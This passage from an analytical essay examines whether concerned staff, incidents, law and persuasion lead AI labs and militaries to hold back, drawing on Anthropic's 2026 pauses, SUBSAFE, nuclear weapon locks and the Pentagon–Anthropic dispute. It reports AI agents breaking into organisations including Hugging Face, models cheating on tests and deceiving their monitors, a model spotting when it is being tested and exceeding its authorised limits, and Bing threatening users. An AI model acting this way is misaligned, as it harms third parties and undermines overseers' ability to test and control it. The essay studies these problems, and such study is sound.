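Few companies have leaders who speak as openly about catastrophe as Anthropic's, so this decision counts against the expectation that concern produces restraint. Anthropic's leaders may have dropped the promise because they were concerned. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) illustrated the reasoning with invented numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic leads the race and a 60% chance when anyone else does, then stopping alone lowers the chance by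 20 percentage points.

The conclusion follows from the numbers, but any developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can choose similar numbers. If three companies each believe they are the most careful, none of them will stop, even if all three are led by people who are sincerely worried.

Anthropic has still held back models and training. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, in the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in October that the company had kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June, and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. In the summer Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. It then halted cybersecurity tests by outside parties and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

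### Staff appeal to the government

On 28 July 2026, about two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint letter asking the US for a way to pace AI. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Both companies endorsed the letter.

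The signatories warned that automating AI research could accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" such development. They asked only for the means to slow down if it becomes necessary, though ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented the letter as a call to slow down.

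The letter also differs from the Google petitions in making no demand on the signatories' employers. It explains that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Employees risked little by signing a letter their company endorsed, and the company gave up nothing by endorsing it. The letter is good evidence that concern reaches the top of these companies. It is also evidence that more than a thousand insiders, some very senior, did not expect to solve the problem by persuading their own managers.

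In September Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, and Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI made the same promise. Thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are letting evaluators in but have not given them all the promised access, partly to protect their intellectual property. Chief executives also promised the White House they would "self-police", which falls well short of an international system for slowing AI development.

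The letter may have encouraged some of this, since executives learned from it that their staff and competitors shared their worries. But the summer's break-ins happened at the same time. For example, it is hard to credit the letter for OpenAI's August pause, because OpenAI's own agents had attacked another company a few weeks earlier.

### A delay without an incident

Staff at both companies were still alarmed in November. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described a widening gap between what the models could do and what people could control. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted their employers to stop training new models. One worry was that training by reward teaches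 models to cheat on tests. Another was that the most advanced models give deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that multiple employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety and had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Anthropic replied that it might slow or hold back releases even when this was costly. OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. The sources aren't a representative sample, because satisfied staff have less reason to talk to a journalist. But they complained after months of pauses, so the pauses had not reassured everyone inside the companies.

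Six days later Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. He said the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If the leading companies are three months apart, a six-week delay is nearly half the gap between them.

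Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable, though the wait doesn't apply to safety research. If it trained three such models a year, the waits would total six weeks.

The announcement can't have been a response to the staff complaints published six days before. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock market listing. The newsletter doubts that the delay is important. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original timetable or can check when training starts, and the company released new versions of its products in September and November. One of StanislavKrym's readers wondered whether Anthropic had finished training one generation of models and would have spent those weeks refining it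 anyway.

Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It is much less clear how much Anthropic gave up. Investors at least did not treat the delay as a serious loss. The newsletter reports that the shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason.

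In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, welcomed Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction, but a far too small one. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China. On that view, six weeks matters mainly if it leads to something longer.

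Anthropic's delay is the clearest recent case of a company holding back without an incident to prompt it. But the chief executive who announced it had been worried about AI for more than a decade. The delay is therefore better evidence of the value of having a concerned person in charge than of an employee's chances of persuading an unconcerned one.

### What ratings can measure

An independent rating could show whether companies with more concerned staff behave better. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. A panel of outside experts grades each company on several dozen indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got a D or lower.

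The three companies with the best grades are the ones whose staff have protested and warned most visibly. Their concern may have improved the companies' practices, but worried researchers may also have chosen to work at the companies that already took safety most seriously. Such grades depend heavily on what companies publish, so they measure promises better than conduct under pressure. The grades also predate every 2026 decision described here, including Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause.

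### Incidents, competition, customers and law

Sorting the decisions by what came before them gives a rough idea of how much the staff mattered.

| Decision | Known staff appeal to the company | Recent incident or failed test | Did the company hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, computing power for Superalignment, 2023–24 | Yes | No | No |
| Google, classified agreement, April 2026 | Yes | No | No |
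| Anthropic, summer pauses, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, August pause, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, release of Astra, September 2026 | No | Tests inconclusive | No |
| OpenAI, September pause, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, pretraining delay, late 2026 | No | No | Yes |

Companies held back in all four cases that followed an incident or a failed test, but in only one of the three cases where staff are known to have appealed without an incident to point to. The table probably understates what staff achieve and overstates how reliably companies respond to incidents, because outsiders rarely hear about a request that a manager grants or an incident that a company ignores.

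Competition explains the retreats better than it explains the pauses. Google cited it when dropping the weapons pledge, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival relaxed its own, and Anthropic made pausing conditional on having a lead. In each case the company weakened a promise that its own concerned people had helped to create. A promise that employees win may therefore last only until a rival catches up.

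Competition for staff can push AI companies toward responsible practices. Amodei says that when a candidate accepts a job because of one of Anthropic's responsible practices, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. An engineer with several job offers could likewise email the companies they turn down and name the practice that decided their choice.

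thezvi likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false impression of what recruits want. Amodei also has an interest in presenting his company as an example to others. Still, the method doesn't require the other companies to share anyone's fears, because they only need to want the same recruits.

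Customers have had mixed effects on safety. The Pentagon rewarded companies that accepted its terms and punished the one that refused. Amodei says that some customers, like recruits, ask Anthropic's rivals for the same safety practices, but he gives no figures. Business customers have reason to avoid a model that goes beyond its instructions, and this concern may have helped persuade OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

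So far, law has done more to make companies disclose information than to make them stop. Securities law gave Anthropic a reason to mention its delay in the prospectus. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and Anthropic wrote one to comply while keeping its own separate policy. thezvi takes this as a warning that companies may submit one document for the law and follow another. Fear of lawsuits may also have contributed to the pauses, since continuing to run a system after it has attacked somebody is hard to defend in court.

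### Who decides how to respond to an incident?

The table supports the view that incidents cause most of the changes in what AI companies do. An employee could argue for years without result, and then managers could pause training within weeks of a model attacking another company. They would probably have paused it even if she had spent those years on technical research instead.

People who favour working inside companies reply that the response to an incident depends on somebody noticing it, explaining to managers what went wrong, and proposing what to stop and for how long. The essay *Ten people on the inside* considers how much a small group of safety-concerned staff could do at an AI company that gives them little support. Such a group would be most useful in the days after an incident, when managers want a plan and few people have one.

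Both views can be partly right. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has one serious incident a year and responds well to 30% of them. If a prepared employee raises this to 40%, the company responds well four times in ten years instead of three, so she is responsible for one good response. An observer who looked only at what happened before each good response would see an incident every time and give her no credit. One well-handled incident in a career could be worth a great deal if the incident is serious enough.

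Some of the evidence from 2026 fits this reply. GPT-6.1 Astra was held back because someone had built a test of whether the model kept within its authorised limits and managers had agreed to take the result seriously. A company without such a test might have released the model and learned of the fault from its customers. Managers can't act on a test that nobody has invented, so here the persuader also depends on the researcher.

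Other evidence counts against the idea that internal concern changes what a company does. OpenAI had many concerned employees when it released Astra, and its testers' doubts did not stop the release. Google had a petition, a detailed proposal and several sympathetic senior people before it made its decision, and it still signed the agreement. Preparation seems to help when managers already believe they have a problem, but it did not convince Google's managers that they had one, because they saw the agreement as good business.

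A better test would compare companies that employ many people who worry about AI with companies that employ few. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused after their models attacked outsiders, but both employ many such people, so comparing them can't show what those people contributed. The case for prepared insiders would be much weaker if a developer with few such employees had a similar incident and paused for just as long, and stronger if that developer carried on or never noticed the incident.

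The outside evaluators now working at OpenAI and Anthropic could also find out who proposed each pause, if the companies gave them the promised access.

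## Can defence departments be made safety-conscious about AI?

The AI companies that held back in 2026 mostly did so after an incident. Armed forces have had deadly accidents for much longer, and they have sometimes responded with strict and expensive safety rules. In the early 1960s, for example, the US Navy began certifying its submarines as safe to dive, and the US government began putting locks on nuclear weapons.

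### Submarines after the Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the USS Thresher, a new nuclear submarine, sank during a deep test dive with 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gave Congress the Navy's best guess at the cause. The submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last maintenance, the shipyard tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the tests did not delay the submarine. It found that 14% of those were substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in all. At least one probably burst. Spray then shorted the electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the pipes carrying the air that should have emptied the ballast tanks.

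The Navy had a worrying test result before the dive but put the schedule first. Within two months of the dive, it had set up SUBSAFE, a certification programme that covers only a submarine's ability to keep water out and return to the surface. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor.

The Navy must certify the design, material, fabrication and testing of every part that matters for those two purposes. It requires "objective quality evidence", such as a signed record of a weld or a pressure test, and keeps that evidence for the life of the submarine. If the record is missing, the Navy will not certify the work, even if it was done well. Before a new or overhauled submarine goes to sea, auditors examine its records and a sample of its equipment. Other audits examine organisations, including shipyards and the Navy's own headquarters. One office sets the technical requirements,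 another manages cost and schedule, and a third audits, so a manager with a deadline can't quietly drop a requirement.

Sullivan counted 16 submarines that the Navy lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, three of them after the Second World War (Cochino, Stickleback and Thresher). In the next 40 years it lost one, the USS Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. At the postwar rate it would have lost about seven. The rate since 1915 would imply about 13, but many of the early losses were primitive boats, so the postwar rate is a fairer comparison. The improvement is still impressive, though better submarine design may also explain some of it.

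Reviews in the mid-1980s found that discipline had weakened. After two decades of success, staff had become complacent and had begun to treat requirements as goals. The Navy responded by giving its safety office more independence. It also makes staff listen each year to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

When the Navy began using computers to steer submarines, it created a separate safety programme for these "fly-by-wire" controls. The U.S. Naval Institute lists that programme alongside SUBSAFE. SUBSAFE's method can apparently extend to software, at least software with one well-defined job.

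### Locks on nuclear weapons

Weak security at allied bases prompted the locks, rather than a stolen bomb or an unauthorised launch. By 1960 the United States had stationed many nuclear weapons with its NATO allies, though American law required the weapons to stay in American custody. Members of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Agnew later recalled seeing allied aircraft loaded with American bombs and ready to fly, guarded by a young American soldier with a rifle.

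Agnew took the problem to Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of the weapons. Its staff had an idea for an electrical lock, now called a permissive action link, that would stop a bomb from arming until somebody entered a code. The committee urged President Kennedy to adopt the idea, and his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, supported it. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered the locks for the weapons in NATO.

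The committee's greatest fear was that a weapon would go off without orders, but many officers were most afraid that it would fail when ordered to work. They objected that a lock might jam, or that the code might never reach a unit whose communications the enemy had just destroyed.

Civilian orders did not always change military practice. The Navy kept comparable locks off its missile submarines for decades. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman missile launch officer in the 1970s, later wrote that Strategic Air Command had set a related unlocking code to eight zeros so that it could not slow a launch. The Air Force has denied ever using such a code. If Blair was right, civilians got the equipment installed without changing what the officers did.

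The Navy changed only after a disaster, but the locks are a more encouraging precedent for persuasion. An inside expert noticed a danger, engineers had a technical fix, and civilians with authority over the armed forces insisted on it. The locks might not have been adopted without both a working design and the committee's pressure.

Both precautions also suited the armed forces' own purposes, since a submarine that sinks on trials can't fight and generals don't want a captain to start a nuclear war without orders. Officers will probably be most willing to accept AI precautions that keep the systems under their command.

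### What armed forces already require

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery mistook a British Tornado aircraft for an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The rules on military AI are mainly meant to prevent accidents like this.

The best-known American rule is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons. It allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires realistic testing, repeated after significant changes. Some autonomous weapons need senior officials' approval before development and again before they enter service. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who worked on policy at the Pentagon, led the group that drafted the directive. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, signed it in 2012, long before the armed forces had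 anything like today's models. Scharre's case suggests that one knowledgeable insider can shape a rule for a large organisation, though it is unclear what the Pentagon would have written without him.

In 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, on the advice of an outside board chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The principle most relevant to loss of control is "governable", which means that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

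The UK Ministry of Defence published similar principles in 2022 and followed them in 2024 with JSP 936, a set of internal rules on dependable AI. The rules require projects to assess ethical risks and to name the people responsible for managing them.

The Pentagon also pays for technical research. Its research agency, DARPA, ran a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems, in which researchers rebuilt parts of an unmanned helicopter's software and proved mathematically that certain faults could not occur. Testers playing the role of attackers were given access to one part of the helicopter's computer and could not take over the flight controls. A later programme, Assured Autonomy, sought similar guarantees for systems that learn. Such proofs need a precise statement of what the software must never do, which is much easier to write for a helicopter's flight controls than for a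 chatbot that plans operations.

### Which of these rules bind?

Pentagon staff must obey a directive, but a defence secretary can rewrite it without Congress's approval. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior reviews in Directive 3000.09 when the military need is urgent. The ethical principles are weaker because nobody faces a set penalty for ignoring them. British internal rules bind the ministry's staff in much the same way, and a later government can replace them.

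In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing by about half. Congress had created the office in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The cut left fewer people to check test results, although the testing requirements remained in place.

A bigger change followed on 9 January 2026, when Hegseth issued an AI strategy for what the administration now calls the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes a subsection on "responsible AI" headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In that subsection, Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The strategy also called for new models to reach users within 30 days of public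 release, and it let a board waive requirements that are not in statute. According to the strategy, moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

People who knew the term "alignment" made that judgement, which is the opposite of what someone trying to make defence departments safety-conscious would want. It also makes the lawful-use clause riskier than it sounds. American law has no general ban on autonomous weapons, so the main limits specific to them are in a directive that the Pentagon wrote and can change, even after a supplier has accepted "any lawful use".

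### From unreliable software to loss of control

Military rules address malfunctions, such as a missile hitting the wrong aircraft, much more directly than the danger of a highly capable system adopting its own goal. Engineers can look for the fault behind a malfunction, but a system that has adopted its own goal may be working very well. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 did mention loss of control, but the term referred to the risk that "unauthorized parties" such as hackers might take over a weapon.

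The directive also leaves out cyber capabilities and systems that aren't weapons, so it would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face. An AI agent that manages supplies or writes software for a headquarters could reach important networks without any of the reviews that an autonomous drone might need.

Some precautions protect against both dangers. An officer who keeps a model off a sensitive network because he fears hackers also limits what a misaligned model could do there. Logs, restricted permissions and fresh tests after every update help whatever causes a model to behave badly. Steinhardt proposes badly engineered software as the starting point, which would lead to these same familiar precautions.

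Tests carry over less well to AI. A pipe joint can't behave differently during an inspection, but an AI system might if it recognises the test, and OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. The "governable" principle has a similar weakness, because people must notice unintended behaviour before they can switch the system off. An official who has worked hard on reliability might even conclude that he has dealt with AI safety and stop there.

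Pentagon officials already worry about hidden behaviour in AI models, but they blame the supplier for it. In March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, warned in a memorandum that an AI model is a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He was writing about sabotage by Anthropic, but a model with a goal that nobody intended might look the same to its users, and a method for finding planted backdoors might also find accidental ones. Researchers could offer such a method without first having to convince the Pentagon that AI could take over the world.

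### The contract with Anthropic

Michael's memorandum came out of a contract dispute described in Judge Rita Lin's order in the California case. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The usage policy for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company received a security clearance while these limits were in force, and in July 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

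That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's new AI platform. Officials asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses", and it dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses from December to March. Amodei argued that current law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans, and that Claude could not yet reliably carry out autonomous warfare. The second argument was the kind of safety claim an engineer might make about a missile. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

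Michael's strongest complaint concerned a meeting on 4 December, where he says Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission, in real time, if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but no commander wants to wait for a supplier's permission during an attack. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, supports the Pentagon with the general argument that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

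Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an undisputed account in Lin's order, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and Claude's capabilities "exquisite", but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. He gave the company three days to agree, or he would label it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

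Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close", which suggests he did not think he was negotiating with a saboteur.

### Two courts, two answers

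Hegseth had used two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

On 27 August Lin ruled that the designation before her was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She found that the company can't see the Pentagon's prompts or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that her ruling permanently blocks this designation. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

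The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but considered them irrelevant. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in her dissent that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

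The Pentagon may therefore continue to remove Claude and to keep contractors from using it in defence work, though the appeals court's ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

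Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still a risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. His account doesn't match the record in California, where the dispute had narrowed to two uses by early 2026.

The majority's reasoning could matter well beyond this contract. Training a model to refuse certain tasks is a standard way to make it safe. If a supplier's power to build in refusals counts as a security risk, a company that wants defence work has a reason to leave out refusals, including some that prevent accidents. The Pentagon understandably wants to know what a model will refuse to do. A published list of refusals, tested before delivery, might satisfy both sides, but the judgment does not require the Pentagon to accept one.

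### How much leverage does a supplier have?

Anthropic was able to say no and survive. It told the court it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts, yet investors valued it at almost $2 trillion when it went public in November. A small company that depended on defence work would have been in a much weaker position.

A supplier also has some influence if officials want its model. The Pentagon reportedly used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, other parts of the government were discussing how to use it, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

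None of this changed the Pentagon's position on the two limits. OpenAI, xAI and Google supplied the classified networks instead. A refusal restrains a customer only if its other suppliers also refuse, which becomes less likely with each added supplier. When every developer has to adopt a safety method, full adoption likewise becomes less likely with each added developer.

Even if a supplier's contract limits how its AI is used, the supplier may not be able to enforce those limits. Lin found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual and that the company could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Anthropic might therefore never have known if an officer had broken the limits.

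Like the Google protests, this dispute was not about misalignment. If a supplier asked for a month to investigate a model that disobeys orders, it would be asking for something the Pentagon also needs. Hegseth's reaction suggests that a supplier should make such a request in private and present it as a performance issue, as Amodei's emails partly did. In his memorandum, Michael cited the company's hostility in the press as one reason to treat it as a greater risk.

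### Could AI companies lower the military's standards?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, describe "safety revisionism", in which AI companies use the terms of safety engineering without adopting its requirements. Their argument is nearly the reverse of what most advocates of persuasion assume, which is that AI companies understand safety and that armed forces need to learn it from them.

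In traditional engineering, society first decides how much risk it will tolerate. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered this kind of analysis, proposed that nuclear power should cause at most 100 deaths a year per million people, and preferably far fewer. Engineers then write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system stays within the limit when used in a particular way. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses safety cases to help set the limit, when a safety case should show that a system meets a limit somebody else has set. The company then decides both how much risk is acceptable and whether its systems stay within that limit.

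Khlaaf and Myers West make a similar complaint about general tests of a model's capabilities. Aviation regulators certify an aircraft type against specific requirements, whereas a high score on a set of puzzles can't show that a model is fit to help select targets. "Red-teaming", in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs, has the same weakness when nobody has specified what the model will be used for. Khlaaf and Myers West fear that an official who hears familiar terms will assume the system has met the standard those terms usually imply, and approve it.

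As an example, Khlaaf and Myers West cite Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to determine how to evaluate large AI models for defence. They say it tested capabilities instead of applying established military standards, and it ended with the creation of a unit for rapid experimentation. This shows that the Pentagon took an approach they consider too weak, but not that the companies' vocabulary caused the choice. Khlaaf and Myers West identify no system that an official approved because he misunderstood the words. Hegseth's strategy openly weakened requirements in the name of speed.

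Their standards also show how far current AI falls short. Engineers use four safety integrity levels, each limiting how often a protective system may fail when it is needed. If no test fails, the number of tests needed for 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the permitted failure rate.

| Safety integrity level | Highest permitted failure rate | Tests needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
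| 1 | 10% | about 30 |
| 2 | 1% | about 300 |
| 3 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.01% | about 30,000 |

The arithmetic holds only if the tests resemble real use and the system behaves the same way in both. An army could run 30,000 tests on a model, though not easily within 30 days of its release. It would be harder to make those tests resemble a war, or to stop a capable model from recognising them as tests.

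That difficulty suggests the best reply to Khlaaf and Myers West, who dismiss claims about a model's own intentions as speculative and want engineers to concentrate on specified uses and measurable failures. They wrote before the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents did something that no specification of their task had included. A traditional safety case could treat such behaviour as a hazard, but estimating how likely it was would require methods from alignment research. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that capability tests can be useful once engineers fit them into systematic safety thinking.

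Traditional safety methods can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had treated the work largely as paperwork. They had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for decades. The Ministry of Defence then created an independent regulator for military aviation. Officials could similarly assume that an AI model is safe because it has behaved well for a year.

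People trying to persuade defence officials should still take the warning seriously. Telling officials that a model has "passed red-teaming" may make them less careful. It would be better to ask what they plan to use the model for, what failure rate they would accept, and who outside the company has checked it.

### Getting in, and being remembered

Secrecy makes it harder to persuade defence departments to take AI safety seriously. Anthropic's clearance for classified work took 18 months of vetting. Without a clearance, people can discuss AI in general with an officer but not the system the officer is about to deploy. Those who have one can't tell outsiders what they have learned. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that military secrecy compounds the secrecy of AI companies. An official may therefore have to judge a model without knowing how the company trained it, while the engineers who do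 know can't see what the official is using it for.

Military officers also typically change posts every two or three years, so a persuader may spend a year winning over a colonel who then leaves for another command. SUBSAFE outlasted its founders because the Navy wrote its requirements into contracts and manuals, and kept permanent offices to enforce them. A test that suppliers must pass before delivery could outlast the person who asked for it. According to Lin's order, the Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each new Claude model before approving it for use. A persuader could try to add a test for misaligned behaviour to that procedure.

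A change of political leadership can undo such work faster than ordinary turnover. The party in power doesn't reliably predict the outcome, since the department adopted its ethical principles in Trump's first term and Hegseth mocked "utopian idealism" in Trump's second. Directive 3000.09, issued under Obama, survived Trump's first term, and Biden's officials revised it in 2023. Rules with supporters among career staff may be more likely to last than one appointee's favourite project. Requirements in statute are safer still, because the board that Hegseth's strategy created can't waive them.

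The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had unusual access. The law required officials to keep it fully informed about atomic energy, its members could inspect military bases, and some served for many years. Congress abolished the committee in 1977, and several committees with many other duties now share oversight of military AI.

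## How much does technical research achieve on its own?

A published safety method remains available whoever is in charge, whereas an officer who takes AI safety seriously may move to another post within three years, and his successor may not care. Any developer can copy the method, so one research team can improve the models of companies it has had no contact with. Research can also make it easier to be cautious. Karnofsky's reckless programmer would ignore a method that slowed him down, but he might adopt one that made his system work better.

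This is the best case for technical research. It depends on methods spreading without persuaders, and at least one safety method has done so.

### A safety method that the industry adopted

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on people's judgements, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People look at two of the system's attempts at a task and say which is better. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each attempt a score. The difference between the scores gives the chance that a person prefers attempt A to attempt B:

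P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two attempts have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person will prefer the first is 50%, and a one-point lead raises it to about 73%. The system is then trained using the reward model, which can score far more attempts than people have time to see. In one early experiment, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip without anyone writing a formula for a good one, using about 900 human comparisons that took less than an hour to make.

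Christiano saw RLHF as a first step towards supervising systems whose work people can't easily evaluate. His manager at OpenAI was Dario Amodei, who had attended the 2013 meeting with MIRI. Amodei convinced him to use real human feedback from the start instead of simulating it. The team later moved on to language models, and by early 2022 OpenAI was using RLHF to make GPT-3 follow instructions. People preferred the answers of an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

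RLHF had a small alignment tax, meaning that the trained models did worse on some standard language tests. OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary text back into training. It released ChatGPT in November 2022, and two months later ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Other developers adopted RLHF or close variants of it.

Customers liked the results of RLHF, so companies had a reason to use it even if their managers weren't worried that AI might escape human control. But RLHF only partly fixes misalignment, because it can also teach a model to convince its evaluators of wrong answers.

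### Did RLHF bring dangerous AI closer?

A method that makes AI more useful also makes it more profitable, which attracts investment and may bring dangerous systems sooner. Christiano accepts that his work had this effect but thinks it was small. His "wild guess" is that all his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

He thinks the work was worthwhile because researchers can't study how a basic method fails until somebody has built it, and because more ambitious proposals for supervising AI use many of the same components. He also argues that companies would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. In his view, holding it back would have led people to underestimate what AI could do, and progress would have been more abrupt when they found out.

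One critic replied that ChatGPT had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion and owed most of its success to RLHF. Christiano thought the free, convenient chat interface mattered more. He agreed that ChatGPT might have added $10 billion to a total that the critic guessed was $200–500 billion, an increase of 2–5%. He estimated that AGI would come 1–4 weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The critic estimated 8–16 weeks, partly because the release had set Google and Microsoft racing each other.

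The participants disagreed about why Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened and insulted some users in early 2023. The critic believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and that its behaviour showed how much RLHF contributed to a usable product. Others blamed poor training data. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, so its behaviour is weak evidence for either view.

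The critic's best point was that if other people would soon have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano did little to speed up AI but also little to make it safer. Christiano can answer that doing the work before it was commercially important gave safety researchers a head start of some years on the next problem. That benefit has to be weighed against the harm of speeding up AI progress, which he puts at a few weeks and the critic at a few months. Both estimates are guesses, but the comparison probably favours Christiano if researchers used the head start well.

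### Would companies have done the work anyway?

RLHF spread because it improved products. How much other safety research would companies do for the same reason? *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigates this using benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. It combines results from a dozen ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, into one capability score per model. It then ranks a few dozen models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measures how well the rankings agree. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and a negative figure that more capable models tend to score lower on safety.

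| Benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 89% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
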